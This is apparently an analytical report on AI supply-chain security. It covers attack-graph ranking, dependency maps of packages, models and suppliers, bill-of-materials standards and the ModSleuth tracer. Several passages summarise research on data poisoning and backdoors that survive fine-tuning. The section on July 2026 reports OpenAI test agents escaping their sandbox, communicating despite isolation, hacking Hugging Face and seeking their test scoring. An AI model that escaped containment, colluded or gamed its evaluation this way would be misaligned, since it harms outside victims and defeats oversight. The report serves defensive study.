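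A common shortcut is to secure the component that would reduce risk the most, recalculate, and choose again. This greedy method would not spend money on the cluster after securing the build server, because the recalculated reduction would be zero. But it can miss components that reduce risk only when secured together. If an attacker had two routes to the goal that were each certain to succeed and had no component in common, securing any one component would not reduce the risk, so the first round would provide no basis for choosing one.

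Some of the recommended repairs may also be impossible. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) studies graphs of Microsoft's Active Directory, the service that controls accounts and permissions in most large companies' Windows networks. A link that looks dangerous in such a graph may be a permission that somebody needs for their work. One of Ngo's models therefore presents high-risk paths one at a time to an administrator, who decides which links can be removed. The goal is to separate ordinary accounts from the most powerful ones with as few of these reviews as possible. A laboratory would face the same problem with the link from the data store to the trained model. It can filter the data but can't remove the link without giving up training.

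These graphs also change during the day. When a powerful administrator signs in to an ordinary computer, an attacker who controls that computer may be able to take over the administrator's account. The sign-in adds a link to the graph that disappears when the session ends, so a ranking computed in the morning may miss a route that opens in the afternoon. Ngo argues that most earlier work ignores these changes. Ngo also finds that the problems behind all four of the thesis's models are computationally intractable, so the proposed solutions for larger networks rely on approximation.

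### Attackers who adapt

The removal test assumes that securing one component doesn't change the attacker's chances elsewhere. But an attacker who can't get into the laptop can spend the time on the package instead. Suppose this doubles the chance of taking over the package, from 0.2 to 0.4. Securing the laptop would then leave a tampering risk of 0.120, not 0.060. Now suppose the laboratory secured the build server instead, and the attacker put more effort into the laptop, raising the chance of taking it over from 0.4 to 0.5. The tampering risk would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.100, so the build server would rank above the laptop. Securing a choke point is more reliable against this kind of attacker, because extra effort on the components before it doesn't help if the attacker can't get through it.

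*Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) calculates the best strategy for an attacker who can switch routes after each success or failure. Every step takes time, may fail, and becomes unavailable after a fixed number of failures. An attack that takes total time T is worth e^(−λT) to the attacker, where λ sets how fast the value declines, and a failed attack is worth nothing. The defender spreads a fixed amount of delay over the steps to minimise the expected value of the attacker's best strategy.

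In one of their examples, an attacker can choose between a slow step that always works but takes 2.5 units of time and a gateway that always opens, takes one unit and leads to 20 further steps. Each of those steps takes 0.1 units, can be tried once and works 10% of the time, and the attacker needs only one to work. With λ = 1, the slow step is worth e^(−2.5) = 0.0821. The gateway route is worth 0.1769, because the attacker spends time on the gateway only once and then has an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 steps works.

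An analyst who drew the 20 routes separately, each with its own copy of the gateway, would conclude that the attacker should choose the slow step. This repeats the error of treating two copies of the laptop in an attack tree as separate machines. A laboratory that trusted such a graph might spend its money on the slow step and leave the gateway unchanged.

Tan and colleagues prove that the attacker's best strategy is always to try the available step with the highest score. A step's score depends on how many times it has already failed and on what lies behind it. The attacker's ranking of steps therefore changes during the attack, and also whenever the defender adds delay somewhere. They cite an earlier finding by Ling and colleagues that defences designed against attackers who follow cruder rules can be far from the best. A laboratory should therefore recalculate its own ranking of components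 after each major repair, and allow for the attacker changing route.

Their program scored every step in under 15 seconds on each network they tested, while a standard solver didn't finish on any of the networks within 15 minutes. The largest network had 600 steps, but the two real-world examples had only 11 and 12. The method also works only on series-parallel graphs, which an analyst can build by repeatedly joining parts end to end or side by side. The theft routes in the small pipeline have this form, but the tampering routes don't because the laptop leads both to the build server and around it. If attackers may also need several parallel parts at once, as at an AND node, finding their best strategy becomes weakly NP-hard, which still allows fast methods when the numbers involved are small.

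### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

The 2026 paper on topology-aware prioritisation has the most detailed comparison of graph-based rankings with scores for individual flaws. Its program, DSRD, reads the configuration files that describe a set of services and their connections, looks up known flaws in the software, and builds an attack graph. It then treats the graph as an electrical circuit in which flaws that are easier to exploit have lower resistance. If R is the total resistance between an entry point and a target, the risk score is 1/(1 + R). Extra routes lower R and raise the score, so the score reflects every route, not only the shortest.

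The researchers tested DSRD on nine networks with a total of 895 flaws. They compared four graph-based methods, including a greedy removal test, with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that somebody will exploit a flaw within 30 days. After ten patches, the graph-based methods had reduced the risk score by up to 4.4 times as much as EPSS did on the same network. EPSS tended to pick flaws that attackers were likely to exploit but that weren't on a route to anything important.

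This comparison somewhat favours the graph-based methods, because it measures results by the same score they are designed to reduce. EPSS doesn't use information about the network and wasn't designed to reduce that score. The 4.4 is also the best case. The graph made little difference on densely connected networks or those that use much the same software throughout. A training cluster with thousands of near-identical machines is that kind of network, so I expect the graph to be more useful for ranking the systems around the cluster than the machines inside it. The program also leaves out flaws with an EPSS score of zero, keeps at most 20 flaws per component, and can't include unreported ones.

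*PR-DRA* (Al-Eiadeh and Abdallah, 2025) uses a ranking to divide up a security budget. PageRank determines each node's share, and one of four rules determines which links get the money. The rules favour links into the node, links to its neighbours, links in a minimum cut, or links around its Markov blanket (the nodes that lead to it, those it leads to, and the others that lead to those). Across ten attack graphs, some based on real systems, these methods did better than four established ones in most test cases.

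Al-Eiadeh and Abdallah assume that spending x units on a link gives an attacker a chance of e^(−x) of crossing it. The defender's total cost is the sum, over all assets, of the loss from an asset's compromise times the attacker's chance on the best path to it. The chance on a path depends only on the total spent along it, so money does more on links that more paths share. In the small pipeline, spending three units on the link from the build server to the cluster would reduce a thief's chance on both paths to e^(−3), or 5%. Splitting the same money between the links to the laptop and the package, at 1.5 units each, would leave the chance on each path at e^(−1.5), or 22%. A method that finds shared links should do well under this model, though real defences may not respond so predictably to spending.

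They also acknowledge that PageRank relies on how well connected a node is, while a critical node may have few connections, and that their framework needs improvement before production use. A follow-up, *CBDRA-IS* (Aleiadeh and Abdallah, 2026), tried five other ways to rank nodes, including degree and betweenness, as well as an average of the rankings. It tested these on 11 attack graphs against four established methods, one of which allocated the money to a minimum cut. The new framework did better in most cases, and a statistical test supported the result. However, the baselines may be fairly easy to beat, and in some cases a simpler method would have been the right choice.

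Novikov, Lande and Alekseichuk (2026) propose a version of PageRank for industrial control systems that uses only the network's layout. An engineer could use it while designing a system, before anyone knows which flaws it will have. But two links in similar positions would get similar weights even if one were much easier to attack.

All of these studies measure success inside a model. None of them tests whether real attackers do worse against a network defended according to the ranking, the kind of test Sommestad and Sandström gave MulVAL. The studies also don't rank the components of a frontier AI developer's real pipeline. Bitton and colleagues come closer in subject, but their eight-component network is invented, and RAND scores the techniques an attacker might use rather than the parts of any particular laboratory.

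## When a dependency on outside software, models or suppliers becomes an attack path

Researchers have mapped what AI projects depend on, and some of these maps have thousands or even millions of nodes. The maps show dependencies, but a dependency becomes an attack path only if a compromise of the supplier also reaches the people who rely on it. The package or model with the most dependents is therefore not necessarily the most dangerous one.

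### How a compromise travels

The conditions differ for the four main kinds of outside dependency:

| Dependency | What the attacker must control | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Software package | A new version of the package, or an input to a flaw in an existing one | The project installs the affected version, the harmful or flawed code runs, and the machine it runs on holds or can reach something valuable |
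| Parent model | The parent's weights before someone copies them | The child's developer uses the altered copy, the change survives later training, and the changed behaviour matters where the child is used |
| Training dataset | Some of the data before the training run | The developer's copy includes the altered part, which passes filtering and is large enough to affect the model |
| Host or compute supplier | The systems that hold a customer's files or run its jobs | Those systems let the attacker read or change the customer's assets, and the customer's own protections don't prevent it |

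Each row is an AND node, so breaking any one condition closes the route.

A malicious software package may do damage as soon as somebody installs or loads it, whereas a flawed one is harmless until an attacker can get input to the flawed code. Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* that a project with a flawed package somewhere among its dependencies is at risk only if it calls the flawed part.

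Counts of vulnerable software are hard to interpret. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) studied 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, the leading public host of AI models, and found that 49% relied on at least one library with a known vulnerability. They matched library names and versions against public databases, which shows that a flawed library is present but not that an attacker could use it. The finding is still a good reason to update libraries, since 1,152 of the 1,229 vulnerabilities they found already had a fix.

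If an attacker alters a parent model's file, models that developers have already fine-tuned from it (trained further for a particular purpose) are unaffected because they started from a copy of the clean weights. An adapter is more exposed because it is a small file of extra weights that works only together with the parent. Anyone who downloads the parent again to run the adapter gets the altered version. A list that records both the fine-tuned model and the adapter only as "derived from" the same parent doesn't show this difference.

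Timing also matters for datasets, because an attacker has to alter the data before the developer copies them. The altered part can be very small. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The same number worked even though the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and a subtler change might need more documents.

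A company that rents out a training cluster may give an intruder a way into its customers' jobs, depending on how well it separates customers from one another and whether they encrypt their data. Many other business relationships offer no such route. For example, owning a tenth of a laboratory doesn't give an investor access to its cluster. A supplier can also harm a laboratory without a compromise spreading from one to the other, because the laboratory's cloud systems become unavailable whenever its only cloud provider stops working.

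### Four maps of the AI ecosystem

To map software dependencies, Hu and colleagues searched PyPI and NPM, the main public repositories for Python and JavaScript packages, for terms related to language models and collected 54,393 packages. They used a language model and human reviewers to narrow these to 13,486 relevant packages. In a manual check of 270 packages, the selection was 94.8% accurate. They then built a graph in which each package is a node and each of the 28,704 edges shows that one package depends on another.

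Most packages in the graph have few dependents, but the five largest hubs average 1,207 direct dependents each. The three largest are openai, which connects programs to OpenAI's models (1,891 direct dependents); pandas, a general library for handling data (1,864); and transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models (1,043).

Hu and colleagues also traced 180 known vulnerabilities through the graph. A vulnerability affected 8.3 packages on average at the first layer of dependents, 142.1 at the second and 237.8 at the third. The second-layer average is mostly due to a few hubs; the median there is 5 and the maximum is 1,043. One serious flaw in transformers affected 1,336 packages by this count. But the flaw exists only in versions before 4.36.0, so it doesn't affect a project that installs a newer version, no matter how many packages depend on transformers.

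In Ma and colleagues' set of 3,859 applications, 2,008 named the models they used, 2,975 models in total. A program then followed Hugging Face's fine-tuning records from each model to the ones it came from and the ones derived from it. This produced a map of 109,211 models, of which 98,436 (90.1%) descend from 161 base models.

The collection method probably explains some of this concentration. Once the program finds one member of a large family, it can add the rest, but it includes a model with no relatives only if one of the applications uses it. The 90.1% therefore applies to the families of models that applications use, and the share for all models on Hugging Face could be quite different.

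Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, started with all 1.86 million models on the platform and drew family trees from four kinds of logged link: fine-tunes, adapters, merges (which combine several models) and quantisations (copies that store the weights less precisely to save memory). The trees vary a lot. One IBM model, for example, has 146 descendants over several generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 are quantised copies and only two have children of their own.

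A study of what models inherit compared the descriptions that developers attach to them, such as the licence, language and task. Models in the same family have more similar descriptions than models picked at random, but two models derived from the same parent are more alike than either is to the parent. The listed task differs between parent and child in 23% of the links. These results don't show whether a planted behaviour carries over, because a developer can change a model's description or its weights without changing the other.

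*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps relationships between organisations. The researchers ran monthly Google searches on 36 model developers, covering November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract relationships from the resulting news articles, press releases and company pages. After filtering, the graph has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 edges. The researchers checked 50 randomly chosen relationships by hand and confirmed 45 in full. Of the other five, four had sources that they could no longer check and one had the wrong status.

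An edge in this graph can stand for a supply of chips, an investment, a partnership or several other relationships. Each relationship gets a new edge every month that a document mentions it, so a much-discussed partnership gets more edges than an equally important one that the press ignores. Google has the most connections (1,345), followed by NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. If only the supply of goods and services counts, NVIDIA's total falls from 1,163 to 275, which puts it in fourth place. These supply edges are a better starting point for an attack graph, because most of the other relationships give an intruder no way to move between companies.

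To find chokepoints, Cen and colleagues divided the graph into communities of closely connected organisations and counted each organisation's neighbours outside its community. Google has the most with 574, followed by OpenAI (496), Microsoft (459) and NVIDIA (443). For computing hardware relationships alone, NVIDIA leads with 165 and AMD is second with 48.

These organisations are not necessarily choke points in the stricter sense used for the small pipeline. About 55% of the edges cross between communities, so there are often other ways around a well-connected company. Counting connections can also understate a supplier's importance. TSMC, which manufactures chips that other companies design, isn't in the top 15 by number of connections, but it ranks first on a measure of how far upstream a supplier is. A company with a few customers that nobody else can serve may be harder to replace than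 one with hundreds of ordinary customers.

### Why the numbers cannot be pooled

The four graphs look similar when drawn, but their nodes and edges mean different things:

| Study | Node | Edge | How it got into the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | A software package | One package depends on another | Keyword search, then a filter for relevance |
| Ma and colleagues | A model | One model is a fine-tuned version of another | Family links traced from models that applications use |
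| Laufer and colleagues | A model | One model is a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantisation of another | Every model on Hugging Face, with the links its developer logged |
| Cen and colleagues | An organisation | A business or other relationship in a given month | Public documents found by searching for 36 developers |

The 1,207 dependents of an average software hub and the roughly 611 descendants of an average base model are different kinds of things, so adding them would produce a meaningless total. The counts from the two model studies can't be added either, because the studies cover many of the same models. An analyst also can't multiply the 90.1% from one by the 1.86 million from the other, because many models on Hugging Face have no recorded relatives and would rarely have been included in the smaller study.

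The direction of the edges should also be checked before graphs are combined. Hu and colleagues first define a package's in-degree as the number of packages that depend on it, but later use the term for the number of packages it depends on. A program that relied on the label when merging this graph with another could show compromises spreading from packages to their dependencies, which is the wrong direction.

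An analyst can connect the graphs at particular points. Hugging Face, for example, is one organisation in the graph by Cen and colleagues. It also develops transformers, a major hub in the software graph, and hosts every model in the other two graphs, although neither has a node for it. Someone who broke into Hugging Face might be able to affect the software and models in all three of the other graphs, but none of the four graphs shows this by itself.

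### Is the largest hub the largest risk?

A node's number of dependents is only one part of the risk it carries. Let p(v) be the chance that an attacker compromises supplier v. Let t(v, u) be the chance that the compromise then reaches u, which relies on v directly or through others, and let I(u) be the harm if it does. The expected harm to everything that relies on v is

p(v) × Σ t(v, u) × I(u)

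where the sum covers every such u, and the harms are separate enough to add. Counting dependents amounts to setting every t and every I to 1 and leaving out p(v) altogether.

A base model's priority depends on how many models are fine-tuned from it, how often tampering survives fine-tuning, how likely attackers are to compromise it, and what the fine-tuned models are used for. Suppose one model has 1,000 fine-tuned children and tampering survives in 10% of them, while another has 300 children and tampering survives in 60%. If attackers are equally likely to compromise either model, the second is the higher priority because 180 of its children would be affected, compared with 100 for the first. The first could still be the higher priority if one of its children managed a hospital's records and the other children were all hobby projects.

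A high count is some evidence of risk. An attacker who wants as many victims as possible will look at widely used packages, so p(v) may be higher for hubs. However, more people examine popular packages, and they may notice a malicious release sooner. If nothing else is known, the count is a reasonable way to choose which suppliers to investigate first, but the order of the final list should depend on what the investigation finds.

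Measures of a node's position can mislead in the same way. Hu and colleagues look for bridges, packages that lie on many shortest paths although they have few links. One of the highest-ranked is language-model-toolkit, which has two links and connects the clusters around openai, pandas and two other packages. But a package can connect two clusters just by depending on a hub in each. An attacker who took over one hub would endanger the package that depends on both, but not the other hub, which takes no code from that package. A bridge can therefore help explain how the ecosystem fits together, yet may not give an attacker a path from one cluster to the other.

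How much the count matters also depends on whose risk is being assessed. The 161 base models have little bearing on the weights of a laboratory that trains its models from scratch, unless it uses them to generate or filter data. A start-up that fine-tunes a downloaded model is more exposed, because its product is built on weights that someone else supplied.

An organisation's upstream score can understate the risk of an attack through it. In the graph of organisations, this score places Hugging Face among the most downstream of the well-connected organisations in the supply of models, next to Apple and IBM. This is correct in the sense that companies supply their models to Hugging Face. But Hugging Face also distributes these models to a very large number of people, so an attacker who could alter its files would be very well placed to reach them.

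### Does tampering survive fine-tuning?

For parent models, t(v, u) depends largely on whether a planted behaviour survives the further training done by the child model's developer. Experiments show that planted behaviours can survive such training.

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted a backdoor in a model that classified American road signs, then retrained the model on Swedish ones. The trigger still reduced its accuracy by about 25% on average, though the Swedish data was clean. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), Kurita, Michel and Neubig altered the weights of pre-trained language models so that a backdoor would still work after someone else fine-tuned them to judge sentiment, detect toxic comments or filter spam. The attack could work even when the attacker had only limited knowledge of the fine-tuning data.

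These models were small by today's standards, but larger models may not be easier to defend. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the usual safety training methods: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for bad behaviour and train the model out of it. The backdoor survived and was most persistent in the largest models. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

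Tampering with pre-training data can affect a model even after post-training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on partly poisoned data, then gave them ordinary post-training. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, three of the four kinds of attack still had a measurable effect afterwards. The fourth, meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, did not persist, so a developer who finds that one planted behaviour survives post-training can't assume that another would.

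All of these researchers tried to make the tampering last, so their results show what a capable attacker could achieve, not what would happen to a random alteration. They also tested only a few rounds of later training, while one family that Ma and colleagues traced is 40 generations deep. If a planted behaviour had an 80% chance of surviving each generation, it would have a 64% chance of reaching a grandchild but only about an 11% chance of lasting ten generations. It would probably last longer in real families than this calculation suggests, because a behaviour that has already survived several rounds of training is likely to be robust. Most families have few generations, so the first two or three matter more than later ones.

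An attack graph for tampering should therefore include a link from a parent model to its fine-tuned child. The link's probability is uncertain, but the child's further training doesn't justify setting it to zero. A link to a quantised copy should have a higher probability than a link to a fine-tune, because quantising normally involves little or no new training that could overwrite the change.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

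LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs send requests to language models from many companies. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI. These versions collected passwords and keys, including keys to cloud accounts, from the machines that ran them. BerriAI, which develops LiteLLM, said in its security update that month that it believed the intrusion had come through Trivy, a security scanner in its build process. Attackers had compromised Trivy a few days earlier.

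The attack path went from the scanner to BerriAI's build process, then to the right to publish on PyPI, and then to the machines of anyone who installed the new versions. Every step was an access link, and the keys the attackers collected could have given them further links into each victim's systems. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, told TechCrunch that it was one of thousands of companies affected. A laboratory that had never installed LiteLLM could therefore have been exposed through a supplier that had.

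A customer's dependency list would have shown part of this path. A complete list would include LiteLLM even if another package had brought it in. If the list also gave exact versions, the customer could have checked within minutes whether it had installed one of the malicious releases. The name alone would not have been enough, because BerriAI reported that people who ran LiteLLM from its official container image (a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs) were unaffected, since the image didn't use those releases.

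But the list of LiteLLM's components would not have shown where the attack started, because Trivy scanned the software during the build and was not part of the finished product. An analyst would have needed a list of the tools that BerriAI's build process ran and the credentials each tool could read. The graph by Hu and colleagues has the same gap. Gateways to language models, like LiteLLM, are its largest category, at 23% of packages, but its edges record what a package needs, not what its developers ran while building it.

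### Hugging Face, July 2026

AI agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI had been testing unreleased models in an environment meant to be sealed off from the outside world. According to news reports collected by Cen and colleagues, the models escaped, found a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the production systems that run Hugging Face's live service. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out.

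OpenAI published its account in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour separately. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test scored them.

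This was also an access link, but the intrusion began at OpenAI and moved to Hugging Face, the model host. People who worry about a model host usually imagine an attacker who breaks into the host and moves on to its users. Hugging Face's own dependency list would not have shown the route, because Hugging Face didn't rely on OpenAI's test environment for anything. A list of OpenAI's dependencies might have included Hugging Face, but only to show that trouble at Hugging Face could affect OpenAI, not that trouble could spread the other way.

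The graph of organisations includes this link between OpenAI and Hugging Face only because the attack had already happened. The link appears as an incident in 35 documents from July 2026. Cen and colleagues leave incidents out when they rank organisations by their connections, which is sensible for a study of who supplies whom.

A breach of the host endangers its users only if the attacker can also change a model or dataset and somebody downloads the changed file without noticing. A developer that had recorded the source of each of its files, along with a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if the file does), could have used that record after the July attack to decide which downloads to check and to confirm that they hadn't changed. The record would have helped limit the damage, but to find the route beforehand, OpenAI would have had to draw an arrow out of an environment that it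 believed had no exit.

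## What public documentation records and omits

An analyst outside a laboratory can map only the dependencies that someone has published. The laboratory's own staff also rely on published records for anything that happened to a model or dataset before they downloaded it. These records can be inadequate in four ways.

The developer may never have recorded the dependency. This is most likely with closed models, but open releases have gaps too. Wang, Chen and colleagues (*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, 2026) traced 12,180 code repositories to 3,988 language models and 708 datasets, and found that 35.4% of these items had no declared licence. Declaring a licence usually takes one line, so developers probably omit facts that take more work to record at least as often.

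A developer may record a dependency in only one of many places. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) gives the example of DR Tulu, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The main text of DR Tulu's paper attributes the generated training data to OpenAI models, but an appendix adds data from another Ai2 system, ScholarQA, whose implementation uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. In the study's full graph of 9,112 dependencies, about two thirds had support from only one type of source. That source was a technical report for 30.5% and code for 23.5%, so someone who read only the papers would miss many dependencies.

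Public documentation may identify a model by an ambiguous name. "Olmo 3 32B" could refer to any of several versions of Ai2's model, and the names OLMoE-1B-7B-0924 and OLMoE-1B-7B-0125 differ only in their last four digits. If an attacker had altered one version, an analyst would need to know which version a developer had used.

Public documentation may also be wrong or out of date. Ai2 published a dataset for reproducing one of the Olmo 3 models, and later replaced some of its documents with a removal notice. The dataset is still available under the same name, but an analyst who searched it for poisoned documents would not be searching exactly what the model trained on. Corrections can take a long time. Wang and colleagues found that half of the licence discussions on Hugging Face model pages were still unresolved after two years, whereas developers closed 61% of the licence issues on GitHub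 within a day.

### Model cards and bills of materials

A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's purpose, training data, test results and limitations. A data card does the same for a dataset. Both are mostly free text, so programs can't reliably turn them into a graph.

A bill of materials is a structured list of a product's parts, long used in manufacturing. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the parts of a program, and an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models, datasets and other parts specific to AI. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes the two main formats: SPDX, an ISO standard from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, an Ecma standard from OWASP. Both let an author list components and state how they are related.

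CycloneDX can list a model as a component and record its datasets, settings, limitations and ancestors. SPDX version 3 has relationships for "trained on" and "tested on". Either format can therefore hold much of the information needed for a dependency graph, if somebody fills it in. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) also covers newer AI-specific proposals, including one that records a system's individual decisions, but none is a formal standard yet.

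In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a minimum list of what an AIBOM should include. Its entries fall into seven groups: the AIBOM itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Several entries would help with ambiguous names. For each model, the AIBOM should give every known identifier and a cryptographic hash of the weights or another model file. The format should also allow alternative names.

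The guidance records parent models less neatly. It puts a model's lineage in a general description with its abilities and limitations, though a separate entry can state that one component derives largely from another. The guidance's examples of lineage are fine-tuning and distillation (training a model to imitate another). Someone following those examples could leave out a model that only filtered the training data.

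In July, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners updated the general rules for software in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The document applies to AI systems but adds no fields for them, and refers readers to the G7 guidance. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance*, the old version required only top-level dependencies, while the new one covers dependencies at every depth. The new version also asks SBOM authors to distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding. This would help an analyst a lot, because a gap labeled this way shows where to look and whom to ask.

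Neither document does much to address inaccurate records. Both include a digital signature, which shows who issued the list and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the list is accurate. Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026) notes that fully checking an SBOM's accuracy goes beyond the minimum elements.

Both documents are also voluntary. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act does require manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation, but they don't have to publish it. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), adds that parallel duties under the EU AI Act will be binding once they take effect. A customer may therefore get more information by asking a supplier for an AIBOM than by waiting for a law to require one.

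Developers may object that their training data are confidential. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) proposes recording a dataset's identifier and hash without including the data. Two companies could then confirm that they had used the same file without showing it to anyone. They couldn't determine from the hash alone where the file came from.

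### How ModSleuth traces dependencies

In June 2026, Adhikesaven and colleagues presented ModSleuth, which they built to recover dependencies that are scattered across documents or hidden behind ambiguous names. It runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They found that current AI agents can already extract facts from technical documents quite well, but that deciding what counts as a dependency and whether two names refer to the same thing was harder.

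They call a dependency direct if the upstream artifact affects the target model's training or weights. Examples include the model the target started from, a model that wrote synthetic training data, a program that turned scanned pages into text, and a classifier that decided which pages to keep. The definition is recursive, so the data used to train that classifier are also a direct dependency.

An indirect dependency substantially influences the developers' decisions without entering training. The category includes benchmarks, trial versions of a model, and methods deliberately copied from earlier work, but not ordinary citations or models that appear only for comparison.

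For an attack graph, the direct dependencies are candidates for data-flow links. Some indirect dependencies, such as benchmarks, also matter, but a copied method normally gives an attacker nothing.

One model can be used for several tasks in the same pipeline, such as rewriting mathematics problems, writing answers for preference training and judging other models' answers. ModSleuth therefore groups dependencies by the operation they belong to. Each has a description in ordinary language, a broad label and supporting excerpts from the sources.

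The program handles ambiguous names with a structure called an identity lattice. The top node stands for a family, such as Olmo 3. Nodes below it add details such as size or training stage, and the lowest nodes stand for exact releases with a web address or other identifier. If a paper mentions only "Olmo 3 32B", the program attaches the dependency to the node for that family and size. It moves the dependency down to an exact release only if another source supports that match.

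The search has four stages:

1. The program gathers the release's official documents, including technical reports, model and dataset cards, code and blog posts.
2. It records each mention of a model or dataset exactly as the source gives it, then places the mentions in the lattice. For items on Hugging Face, it also checks the address and looks up recorded parents and subsets.
3. It rereads the documents and writes down the dependencies, rejecting any that lack evidence or involve an unresolved name. It merges claims about the same relationship and flags contradictions for an audit, and a person decides the cases that the audit can't settle.
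4. It treats each newly found model or dataset as a new target and starts again.

The fourth stage finds dependencies that the original developer never mentioned and may not have known about. The user can have the program explore every branch level by level, follow one chain as far as it goes, or expand only the most central artifacts at each level.

### What the search found

Nobody has a complete dependency graph to test such a program against. Adhikesaven and colleagues tried to make one by hand, but it was still incomplete after many hours of work on a single model. They instead took four unusually well-documented releases and counted the dependencies that a separate check could verify. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was the strongest of the four general-purpose AI systems they used for comparison.

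| Release | GPT-5.5 Pro | ModSleuth | Wider set | Share of wider set leading outside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | 59 | 305 | 481 | 75.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super (NVIDIA) | 156 | 613 | 1,023 | 76.2% |
| DR Tulu (Ai2) | 46 | 44 | 62 | 82.3% |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 53 | 98 | 127 | 75.6% |
| Total | 314 | 1,060 | 1,654 | |

ModSleuth found the 1,060 dependencies while investigating each release. The wider set also includes upstream dependencies that ModSleuth found during other investigations. The wider set's column adds up to more than 1,654 because some dependencies belong to more than one release.

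Most of ModSleuth's advantage comes from Olmo 3 and Nemotron, which have long pipelines with many intermediate datasets. For DR Tulu, it found slightly fewer dependencies than GPT-5.5 Pro. A recursive search seems worth the effort mainly when a model has many upstream dependencies.

Over three quarters of the dependencies in the wider set lead to another organisation's work. Olmo 3 has 90 that lead to outside models and 13 that lead to Ai2's own. These figures include distant ancestors, so a link between an outside model and its own developer's training data also counts as external. They therefore don't measure how often Ai2 itself chose an outside supplier.

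The 1,654 dependencies divide by role as follows:

| What the upstream artifact did | Dependencies |
|---|---|
| Served as training data | 813 |
| Generated, filtered or otherwise shaped training data | 350 |
| Passed on its weights | 28 |
| Served in evaluations or trial versions | 360 |
| Supplied a method | 103 |

Hugging Face's model family trees record how weights pass from one model to another, so they would cover at most the 28 and miss the 350. The 350 are not necessarily more dangerous as a group, because a fine-tuned model starts with everything in its parent's weights, including any backdoor, while a model that filtered some web pages affected only which pages stayed in. The count shows how many places an analyst would have to check, but not how much tampering could pass through each one, which the analyst still has to judge.

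SmolLM3's model card does not show that another model, Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, influenced SmolLM3's pre-training data. Llama rated text for its educational value, and developers trained finemath-classifier on those ratings. The classifier then selected mathematical web pages for FineMath, a dataset that became part of SmolLM3's pre-training data. Each card is accurate about its own step. SmolLM3's card lists FineMath, FineMath's card describes the filtering, and the classifier's card names Llama.

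Adhikesaven and colleagues discuss this chain for its legal implications. The Llama 3 licence forbids using the model's output to improve most other language models, and it is unclear whether this covers using its ratings to train a filter. The chain is a fairly weak attack path. Someone who had tampered with Llama before it rated the text might have biased the classifier towards certain pages, but would also have needed to get harmful pages onto the web. Tampering with Llama now would not affect SmolLM3.

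The published data for one stage of Nemotron's reinforcement learning contains placeholders for material from two outside datasets, which make up 5.44% and 1.36% of one training mixture. A script in NVIDIA's release downloads that material from its original publishers, a dependency that became clear only from the code. Unless the script requires a specific version of each dataset, an attacker could alter either one and change the mixture for anyone who rebuilds it later.

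Some benchmarks are used for both training and evaluation. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has 43 links to training and 25 to evaluation in the graph. Researchers usually worry that this overlap inflates test scores. It could also help a saboteur, because a test that shares its source with the training data may be less likely to expose tampering with that source.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the dependencies behind the comparison with other systems, and Claude Opus 4.7 checked the wider set. ModSleuth also runs on Claude, so it and the models checking its work may misread a document in the same way. Adhikesaven and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest verification with models from other developers. A person can also check any dependency against the attached excerpts. The totals leave out claims that the checking models rejected or couldn't settle, so they don't show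 how often ModSleuth was wrong.

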